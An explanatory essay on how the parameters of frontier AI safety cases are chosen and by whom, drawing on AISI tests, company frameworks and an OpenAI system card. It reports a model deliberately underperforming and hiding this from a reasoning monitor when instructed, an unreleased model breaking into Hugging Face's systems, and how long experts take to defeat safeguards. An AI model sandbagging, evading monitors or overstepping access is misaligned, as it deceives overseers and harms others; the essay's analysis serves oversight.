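# Who should choose the key parameters in an AI safety case

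## What is an AI safety case, and which parts of it are choices?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator would not license them without one. Since 2024 the idea has spread to the companies that build the most capable AI models ("developers"), which can use a safety case to decide whether to release a model.

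In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, one of the two founding texts on the subject, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) insist that a safety case must make an argument about outcomes. A developer that lists its test results, or proves that it followed good practice, still has to explain why this shows that the risk is tolerable. Readers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

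Writing a safety case requires decisions that the test results leave open, such as how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets, when testers may stop, and how much risk is too much. Each of these is a parameter, meaning an assumption or setting that someone must choose and that can change the conclusion. Developers currently make most of these choices, and they have an interest in releasing their models.

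### A small example

Suppose a developer claims that its new model does not give a novice serious help with a cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a long safety case for this claim, and a shorter version is enough to show the parts.

The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Nobody could test its first wording, because "novice", "serious help" and "cyberattack" are all vague. Goemans and colleagues make it more specific. The attacker is a "technical non-expert", the method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure. Help is serious if it raises this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

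The argument connects this claim to something a tester can measure. Part of it is splitting the risk into smaller pieces. Cyber risk divides into kinds of attack, and the chosen kind divides into finding a flaw and exploiting it. The rest is substituting a test for the real task. No one will let a novice attack a real power station, so testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Splitting works only if the list of pieces is complete, and substitution works only if a model that fails the exercises would also fail against the real target.

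The evidence is the model's scores and the support for those assumptions: experiments on how well real novices and apprentices do at the same exercises with only a search engine, expert opinion, and an independent review of the test logs. The context is which version of the model the case covers, who can use it, and how they get access. A case for a model that people use through the developer's servers does not carry over to one that anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off downloaded copies.

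A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine one of these steps if it were true. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", which unexpected turbulence higher up would undermine. In the cyber case, one defeater is that the testers may have picked exercises at which the model happens to do badly. A safety case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

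The example is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out three further arguments in *Safety Cases*, the other founding text. A developer can argue that control measures would stop the harm, that the model is trustworthy and would not cause it, or that credible AI advisers vouch for the model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expected developers to rely on these in roughly that order as models grew stronger. The move away from inability had begun by May 2025, when Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. It covers a model that can help with serious harm, where the developer relies on filters, monitoring and account bans to keep that help from bad actors. This kind of case requires nearly all the same choices as an inability case,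 plus some new ones, such as how fast the developer can repair a filter once somebody breaks it.

### Where the method came from

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other British industries followed after disasters of their own: the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, the regulator, not the firm, decides how safe is safe enough. The firm has a great deal of freedom in how it meets that goal, on the reasoning that it knows its own system best and that detailed rules lag behind the technology.

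Safety cases have a weaker record than their wide use suggests. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review found that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but they accept that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible and that there is no conclusive evidence that it works.

The AI field nonetheless adopted safety cases quickly. The two founding texts appeared in March and October 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) began a research programme on safety cases in 2024 and borrowed the Ministry of Defence's definition. It also asked that future cases state their parameters, such as whether the people who play the attacker in a test may keep refining the same trick. Google DeepMind (2025) added safety cases to its release process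 in February 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model needs a safety case once it reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. But developers do not yet give customers a safety case for the underlying model that customers could build into their own, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

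Some safety engineers think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In older industries, engineers develop a safety case alongside the system, from the first design to decommissioning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases mostly argue, at the moment of release, that testers found nothing wrong. Nobody would accept an aircraft engine on that basis. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference arises because engineers specify what an engine will do before they build it, whereas developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. An AI safety case therefore relies heavily on tests, and so on whatever its writers assumed when they designed them.

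### Five parameters

Attacker strength is the skill, money, time, access and number of attempts that the authors assume for a person trying to misuse or steal the model. In the example, the word "novice" sets the attacker's strength. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 case defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" at misuse as more than two weeks of work. A computer science graduate with $50,000 falls outside that definition, so even a sound case about novices does not cover her.

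Elicitation effort is how hard testers try to bring out a model's full capabilities, using tools, computing budget, prompting and further training. It affects how to read the scores in the example, because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues require more effort for more capable attackers, from modest effort for an amateur to the best available technique for a state. At the demanding end, testers keep revising prompts, tools and training until the gains diminish, and ideally until no known method would predictably bring another large gain. Someone has to decide when testing has reached that point. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think a developer may be able to defend that decision when the concern is human misuse, because it can give its testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version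 of the model without safety training. They see no clear way to justify the decision when the concern is a model acting on its own, because there is no human attacker to measure the effort against and the model may underperform on purpose.

Threat scope, which enters at the splitting step, is the list of harms, actors and routes to harm that the case covers. The example covers software flaws in infrastructure but not phishing or writing malware, which a full case would also have to address. The template recommends testing at least the easiest routes, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Even then, a developer working alone may not know about attack methods that governments keep secret, and nobody can list in advance the kinds of attack that AI itself makes possible. For those new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring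 after release. Google's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from automated AI research and misaligned models, and leaves other risks to other company policies.

The acceptability threshold is the level of risk below which a system counts as safe enough. In the example, it is implicit in the word "serious", and any help that leaves the novice short of apprentice level counts as tolerable. Goemans and colleagues don't say how much cyber risk society should accept overall, because they regard that as a normative question outside the scope of their paper. The founding texts do give illustrative numbers. Buhl and colleagues suppose a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The 2024 framework of Clymer and colleagues uses a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which might mean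 thousands of deaths, over the period of deployment. If that period is a year, the second limit is 10,000 times looser than the first. Neither group recommends its figure, but two careful teams writing in the same year could use numbers that far apart without either seeming unreasonable.

Another choice is how long the case should stay valid. A test score from March reflects the tools that testers had then, and a novice who uses the same model a year later may have much better ones. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a margin for one year of improvement in prompting and tools and for a certain amount of extra training, after which the developer has to write a new case. The 2025 misuse case assumes that the developer can spot a rising risk and bring it back down within one month, a period it calls "an arbitrary stand-in".

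### Values, facts and testing decisions

Changing any one of these five choices can turn a pass into a fail. They are not all the same kind of choice, and the person best placed to make one may be the wrong person to make another.

The acceptability threshold is a value judgment. No experiment can determine how many expected deaths per year are acceptable, and knowing how to train a model gives a developer no special authority to decide, especially when most of the people at risk have no say in the company. Buhl and colleagues note that in regulated industries the regulator typically sets the objectives, and that where a developer sets its own, reviewers should assess that choice too.

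The number of attempts an attacker makes and the amount of money he has are facts that have to be estimated. Each has a true value, even if nobody knows it yet, and later events may show whose estimate was close. The natural choice to make the estimate is whoever has the best information and the least to gain from the answer, but the best-informed party is often not the one with the least to gain. A security agency may know of attacks that the developer has never heard of, while the developer can see in its logs how people try to get round its filters.

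Decisions about testing include when to stop, which exercises to use and whether to train the model further before scoring it. The developer has its largest advantage in these decisions because it knows the model and owns the computers. It also loses money and time with every extra week of testing. Goemans and colleagues list commercial pressure to deploy among the reasons testers might choose tasks that make the safety case look stronger than it is.

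Most real parameters mix these kinds. How much a typical novice can spend is a fact, but guarding only against the typical novice, and not the richest one in a hundred, is a value judgment. A single dollar figure in a table combines both. The point at which testers stop also involves a value judgment, because it implicitly sets how large a chance of missing something the developer will accept. So when Google writes that "expert-driven estimates of other parameters" will help it assess the remaining risk, a reader would want to know which of those parameters also involve value judgments.

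A developer's stake in the result matters more for some of these choices than for others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) warns that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a case that the developer writes for itself. Events may eventually expose bias in an estimate of fact, but they can't expose bias in the threshold, because no outcome can prove a tolerance for risk mistaken.

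Pension funds have had a similar arrangement for much longer, long enough for promised payments to come due. An actuarial assumption is an estimate, such as a future investment return or lifespan, used to value promises that fall due years later. An employer that assumes a high return can set aside less money today. Like the novice's $30,000, the assumption is an uncertain number that an interested party may choose and that can decide whether a test is passed.

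## How much can the choice of a parameter change the conclusion?

Some parameters hardly matter. If a model scores far below the pass mark on every dangerous task, its developer can double the attacker's assumed budget and still reach the same conclusion. The parameters worth arguing about are those where a plausible change would reverse the conclusion.

### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose a developer's filters stop 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The developer will release the model if a determined attacker has less than a 10% chance of ever getting through. Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds p, here 0.1%. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

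1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of success, just under the limit, while one who makes 5,000 attempts against the same filters has about a 99% chance. The case passes for an attacker with 105 attempts and fails for one with 106, so the conclusion depends on which attacker someone chose to assume.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts usually aren't. If there is a 10% chance that the filters have a flaw, and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time with the flaw and never without it, the average success rate is still 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 6%, compared with 9.5% if attempts were independent, and it can't exceed 10% however many attempts are made. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts has a higher chance instead. If the success rate starts at 0.1% and doubles after the first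 50 attempts, the chance over 100 attempts is 14%. A success rate per attempt is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also explains how the attempts are related.

Threat scope can change the conclusion just as much. Suppose that the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm per year and that there are three routes to it: a customer misuses the model (0.2% a year), an outsider steals it (0.3%), or an employee copies it (1.5%). Even if all these estimates are accurate, a case that counts only the first two routes gives a total of 0.5% and passes, while one that counts all three gives about 2% and fails.

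A developer can get a similar result without leaving anything out by writing a separate case for each route. Three routes at 0.6% each would pass as separate cases but fail if a single case covered all three.

### Where the choices sit in a cyber safety case

The argument in the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues, the source of the earlier novice example, goes from a broad goal down to a test score. The table lists the steps of the argument in order and what someone has to choose at each one.

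| Step | What the developer argues | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | The model poses no unacceptable risk | The acceptability threshold |
| Kinds of risk | The list of risks is complete, and the total is tolerable as well as each part | Threat scope |
| Kinds of cyberattack | Every attack is either of a known kind or new | Nothing for the split itself, but for new attacks, how fast the developer must notice and respond |
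| Attacker, method, target | If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it can't help with harder ones | Attacker strength and threat scope |
| Exercises | The exercises resemble the real attack | Which exercises to use |
| Pass mark | A score below the mark means no serious help | Where the mark lies, and whose scores set it |
| Test format | The formats cover the ways an attacker might use the model | Whether the model works alone, with a tester's help, or as an assistant to human volunteers |
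| Effort | The testers drew out as much as the attacker could | Elicitation effort |
| Result | The model scored below the mark | Nothing, if a reviewer confirms the score |

Only the bottom row is free of choices, and it is the one most likely to appear in a headline.

Several of the choices are looser than they look. Goemans and colleagues state the threshold in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and they accept that words leave a lot of room for interpretation. The pass mark rests partly on volunteers' scores, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. The template counts only a rise in the attacker's skill as help, so it would miss a model that let a competent criminal repeat the same attack a hundred times a day. Goemans and colleagues list this gap as a task for future research.

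Doubts about individual components also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculated that, for a fragment of this template with only seven components, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in their choice of exercises. At 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 70%. These figures assume that the argument needs all seven components and that the doubts about them are independent. A case with several separate lines of argument for the same claim could do better.

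### What more testing effort reveals

Researchers have measured the effect of elicitation effort mostly by varying how much computing a model may use on a task. They measure that computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published results from their private cyber exercises with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so there was no obvious budget at which to stop testing. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.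 If a safety case set its threshold at 20%, this model would fall below it with the smaller budget and could exceed it with the larger one.

AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, used newer models and found larger effects. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer that promised not to release a model able to do a full day's hacking could therefore keep or break that promise with the same model, depending on the token budget it used in testing.

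The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that relies on small-budget tests to decide how long a safety case stays valid will probably set the expiry date too late.

Testers also choose how often to repeat a test. One of AISI's exercises simulates an attack on a network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. No model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a tester would have an 80% chance of recording a failure if they ran the exercise once, and about a 50% chance of recording only failures if they ran it three times.

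AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. These figures make it possible to check whether the token budget used for testing in a safety case is consistent with the resources the same case assumes an attacker has. Goemans and colleagues assume their "technical non-expert" has up to $1,000 and several weeks, and $1,000 would pay for about 100 such runs. A single attempt with 2.5 million tokens, the budget behind AISI's earlier estimates, represents an attacker with much less money. By the template's definition this is too little elicitation, because the testers have done less than the assumed attacker foreseeably could.

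The 2025 misuse case by Clymer and colleagues gives its novice up to $30,000, enough for about 3,000 runs. If each run had a 0.1% chance of success, a number invented for illustration, this novice would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 10% for the novice in the first paper. The two papers may have different attacks in mind, so neither figure has to be wrong, but a reader who saw only the word "novice" could not tell how far apart they are.

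Better tools can also raise a model's score. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic setup needed. So how much a model can do with 2.5 million tokens also depends on who wrote its tools.

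Time limits vary just as widely. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of AI hacking skills, limits each task to two hours and to 150 or 500 steps, depending on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts had its new model attack a widely used browser without their help. The model first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to break the official release. With a two-hour limit, the test would have found no successful attack.

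### Where more effort changes little

Extra computing does not always raise a model's score. On a health benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. But it cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, suggesting that the gains may not hold for all software tasks.

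*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether AI agents limited to 5 million tokens can turn their abilities into cheap tools that work at scale. Removing the limit helped some agents a great deal, but most still fell short. In 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent stopped by its own choice. One of these agents concluded that a job with millions of items contained only 49, answered those, and declared the task complete with almost all its tokens unused. A higher limit would not have helped that agent, but better instructions might have.

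Further training made little difference in one of OpenAI's biology tests, where the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.13, and a version trained to be helpful without refusing scored 12.58. Lower scores are better, so both versions fell well short of the warning threshold of 9.40. The threshold is less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls setting it "difficult" and based it on a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

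A test can also make a model look too capable. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, and that real work is messier. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public cyber benchmark, but suspects that the score is inflated, possibly in part because the model remembered old vulnerabilities. The same paper notes that a test can also make a model look less capable than it is, when the model fails because of a broken server or a CAPTCHA that a human accomplice would clear in seconds. Testers can clear such obstacles by hand on a few tasks, but not on hundreds.

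In a safety case that argues from inability, understating the model's ability is the worse error, because it can let a dangerous model through, whereas overstating it may delay a harmless release. In the cyber results, nearly all the larger budgets raised the measured ability, which means that tests with smaller budgets had understated it.

### How long safeguards hold

OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about cyberattacks for its strongest models. It rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model has to rest on safeguards, so the question about attacker strength becomes how much work it takes to get past them.

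AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a method that reliably defeats them across many harmful requests. For two models released six months apart, the time for requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team, reports times from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours for recent models from different companies. On a single model, the time was about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. If a developer assumed that attackers give up after an hour, it could therefore make a sound safety case for that model on biological misuse but not on the other requests.

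AISI has eventually defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested. Every one of those systems therefore fails if the assumed attacker is skilled and patient enough, and a developer can pass only by assuming a weaker one. That may be reasonable, because AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, and its experts have had help that criminals lack. For one round of tests, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. But testers stop after a few days or weeks, while the public includes many people who can keep trying for months and share what works. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and nobody has a good way to convert seven expert hours into a number of novices.

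The number of attempts also matters when interpreting refusal rates. In OpenAI's tests of cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and the model had no other protection, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against Sol. With 50 tries, both figures would be about 99% or higher. These are not estimates of real risk, because OpenAI has other protections, including filters and account monitoring. But they show that an improvement in refusal rate can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success over ten tries and still make almost no difference over 50.

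### Showing the dependence in a table

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a conclusion with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table shows the results for the invented filter at the start of this section. Each cell gives the chance that the attacker gets through at least once, and results that fail the 10% limit are in bold.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
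|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | **39%** |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | **63%** | **99%** |
| 1% | 9.6% | **63%** | **more than 99%** | **more than 99%** |

A developer that reported only the second cell of the middle row would truthfully state a risk of 9.5% and a pass. The full table also shows that the pass has almost no margin, and that an error of a factor of ten in either input would reverse it. A reviewer who doubts the figure of 100 attempts can look up the result for a different number without redoing the analysis. The reviewer and developer can then discuss the evidence on how often attackers try.

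A developer can still choose a flattering range for the table. With columns for 10, 50 and 100 attempts, the middle row would contain only passes. Whoever checks the case therefore needs some say over the range as well as the central value. Real cases also have far more than two uncertain inputs, and a table with twenty dimensions would be unreadable. A practical version would vary one input at a time and rank the inputs by how much they change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a similar ranking for defeaters, based on how much they would damage the conclusion, how likely they are to be right and how much work it would take to settle them.

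Published AI safety documents seem to offer only pieces of such a table. Goemans and colleagues' template has no such table, and full safety cases are still scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". The Astra system card comes close with a plot of how often the model withstands an attacker as the number of attempts grows, where the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Because the attackers adapt to the model's answers, the curve does not assume that attempts are independent. But it covers the model without the filters that surround it in use, and it does not mark the number of attempts at which the decision to release should change, as a sensitivity table would.

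Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades many of its claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". A reader could still test an argument of that kind by changing one "unlikely" to an even chance and checking whether the conclusion still holds. This test seems harder to apply to the report's claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", because a route to harm that nobody has thought of has no stated likelihood to change.

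## Who chooses the parameters today?

AI developers mostly choose the parameters themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a company policy for finding and measuring severe risks and deciding whether a model may go ahead. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so the company settles much of the argument, including which threats count and how strong an attacker to assume, before anyone starts on the safety case for a particular model. Laws in California and the European Union now require such documents but leave most of their content to the company.

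### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the central role to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group makes a recommendation on each model, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

| Parameter | OpenAI's rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strength | In biology, a "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background | The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models |
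| Elicitation effort | Testers try to match what the assumed attacker could get out of the model, using the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses | OpenAI's testers, though the group can ask for deeper tests |
| Threat scope | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI, on advice from the group |
| Acceptability threshold | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The group recommends, and company leadership decides |

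The last row contains no number. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not specify how likely such harm must be for the risk to be too high, so the group has to judge each case individually. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results. Outside expert opinion is optional.

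Anthropic and Google DeepMind also kept most of these decisions inside the company under the 2025 versions of their frameworks. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' policies, Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed and approved the response plan once a model reached an "alert threshold".

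### How well the frameworks state their assumptions

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

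The median score was 17% on the risk analysis criteria, which cover whether a company states how much risk it will accept and justifies the thresholds that follow from it. A company that copied the best performer on every one of these criteria would score only 39%. Doing the same for governance, meaning who decides and who checks, would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have no good example yet of a stated and justified risk tolerance. All twelve scored below 25% on defining one. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies it. Outsiders can't see this implied tolerance or notice when it loosens.

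Many of the frameworks are also vague about who makes the final decision. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and do not make clear who can veto a release. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or fail to meet. The scores also depend on the standard, which comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. A different team would probably arrive at different totals. The finding on risk tolerance seems more reliable, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a measurable limit.

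OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the new laws. In it, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This improves on the practice the study criticised, although OpenAI still doesn't define "acceptable" with a number. Several senior staff can propose changes to the document, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. Two boards see material changes "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the reasons within 30 days.

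Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the older framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How a definition of harm sets the threat scope

The first version of OpenAI's framework covered persuasion. The highest risk level in that category described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. A tracked threat also has to be "instantaneous or irremediable", which excludes damage that builds up slowly and is in principle reversible. Hundreds of influence campaigns over several years might do lasting harm to a country's elections and still meet neither criterion.

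OpenAI still prohibits political manipulation with its products and investigates misuse, and it argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, agrees that society has to respond but argues that OpenAI still has a responsibility of its own. Google keeps harmful manipulation in its framework. The two companies had access to much the same research and reached opposite answers, so the research probably didn't settle the question for either of them.

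Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list in the 2026 governance framework, which also sets a far lower threshold for harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The capability levels for biology and cyberattacks still have almost the same wording as in the older framework, so the lower threshold does not by itself make a model reach a dangerous level any sooner. For manipulation, OpenAI sets out no capability levels, so a model can't yet fail on it. OpenAI calls its approach to this threat "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

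### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with four sets of questions about laboratory work, to judge whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A model that can do so reaches the level OpenAI calls "High", one below "Critical". Astra's training makes it refuse dangerous requests, so it refused to answer some questions. Refusals are hard to score because they don't show whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer.

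| Test | Score if refusals count as wrong | Score if refusals count as right | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | **90.0%** | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The choice changes only the result of the hands-on knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped another 16, so counting those as correct brings the total to 54. A third method is to exclude those 16 questions, as SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, did in its evaluations. This would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is still above the threshold. Astra's score therefore triggers a warning unless refusals count as wrong answers.

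Counting refusals as successes may overstate what Astra can do, in which case OpenAI pays for safeguards it did not need and turns away some legitimate users. It is still the cautious choice, because it makes OpenAI less likely to understate a dangerous ability, which is the worse error. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that the choice is defensible. She objects that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a technical choice, and outsiders cannot contest a value judgment they do not recognise as one.

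The caution had little downside for OpenAI in this case, because it already treated Astra's predecessor as High in biology and two of the four tests were above their thresholds without any adjustment.

The rule also covers only refusals that the testers can recognise. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer gets no credit for that question. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. These results are not evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted, but OpenAI writes that if it did, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

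### Less cautious choices

The thresholds in the same table are more lenient towards the model than the scoring. OpenAI set three of them at roughly the 80th percentile of experts. On the virology test, the average expert scored 22% and the threshold is 31%, so a model as good as the average virologist would not trigger a warning. Yet constant access to an average virologist would help a novice a great deal. One defence of the high thresholds is that making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Astra scored far above the threshold, so setting it high made no difference this time, but it could delay the warning for a weaker model.

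Another permissive assumption is OpenAI's hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This makes OpenAI less worried about a single dangerous answer getting past one layer of its biological safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dangerous request has a 10% chance of getting through and that the attacker gets one try at each step. Someone who needs help with five steps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding if the tries are independent, while someone with laboratory training who is missing only one step has a 1 in 10 chance. Because the risk varies so much with the number of steps, a reviewer would want to see the evidence for the hypothesis.

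OpenAI also released Astra although its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company regards the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main protection. Astra did better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI added new monitoring for customers' use of the model. But OpenAI alone could decide how much loss of visibility into the model's reasoning was tolerable. Martino Lena uses this as an example of a question that better science would not settle by itself.

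The acceptability threshold can also depend on what competitors do. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can use the other model. But several companies measure risk against competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that their standards could all fall together.

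OpenAI's choice of what to monitor proved optimistic. It had focused on internal use of its strongest models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After the Hugging Face break-in, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. A developer that assumes less risk can avoid using that much computing on monitoring.

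The same summer, OpenAI had to apply for the first time a rule in its framework that required it to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified what adequate safeguards for that level would be. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. This was a cautious reading of incomplete evidence. By August 18 it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and begun to introduce stricter security requirements. Some Astra training continued under the new requirements. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. The delay was probably expensive, but OpenAI was defining the standard while preparing to release the first model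 that would have to meet it.

### A dissenting report and a veto

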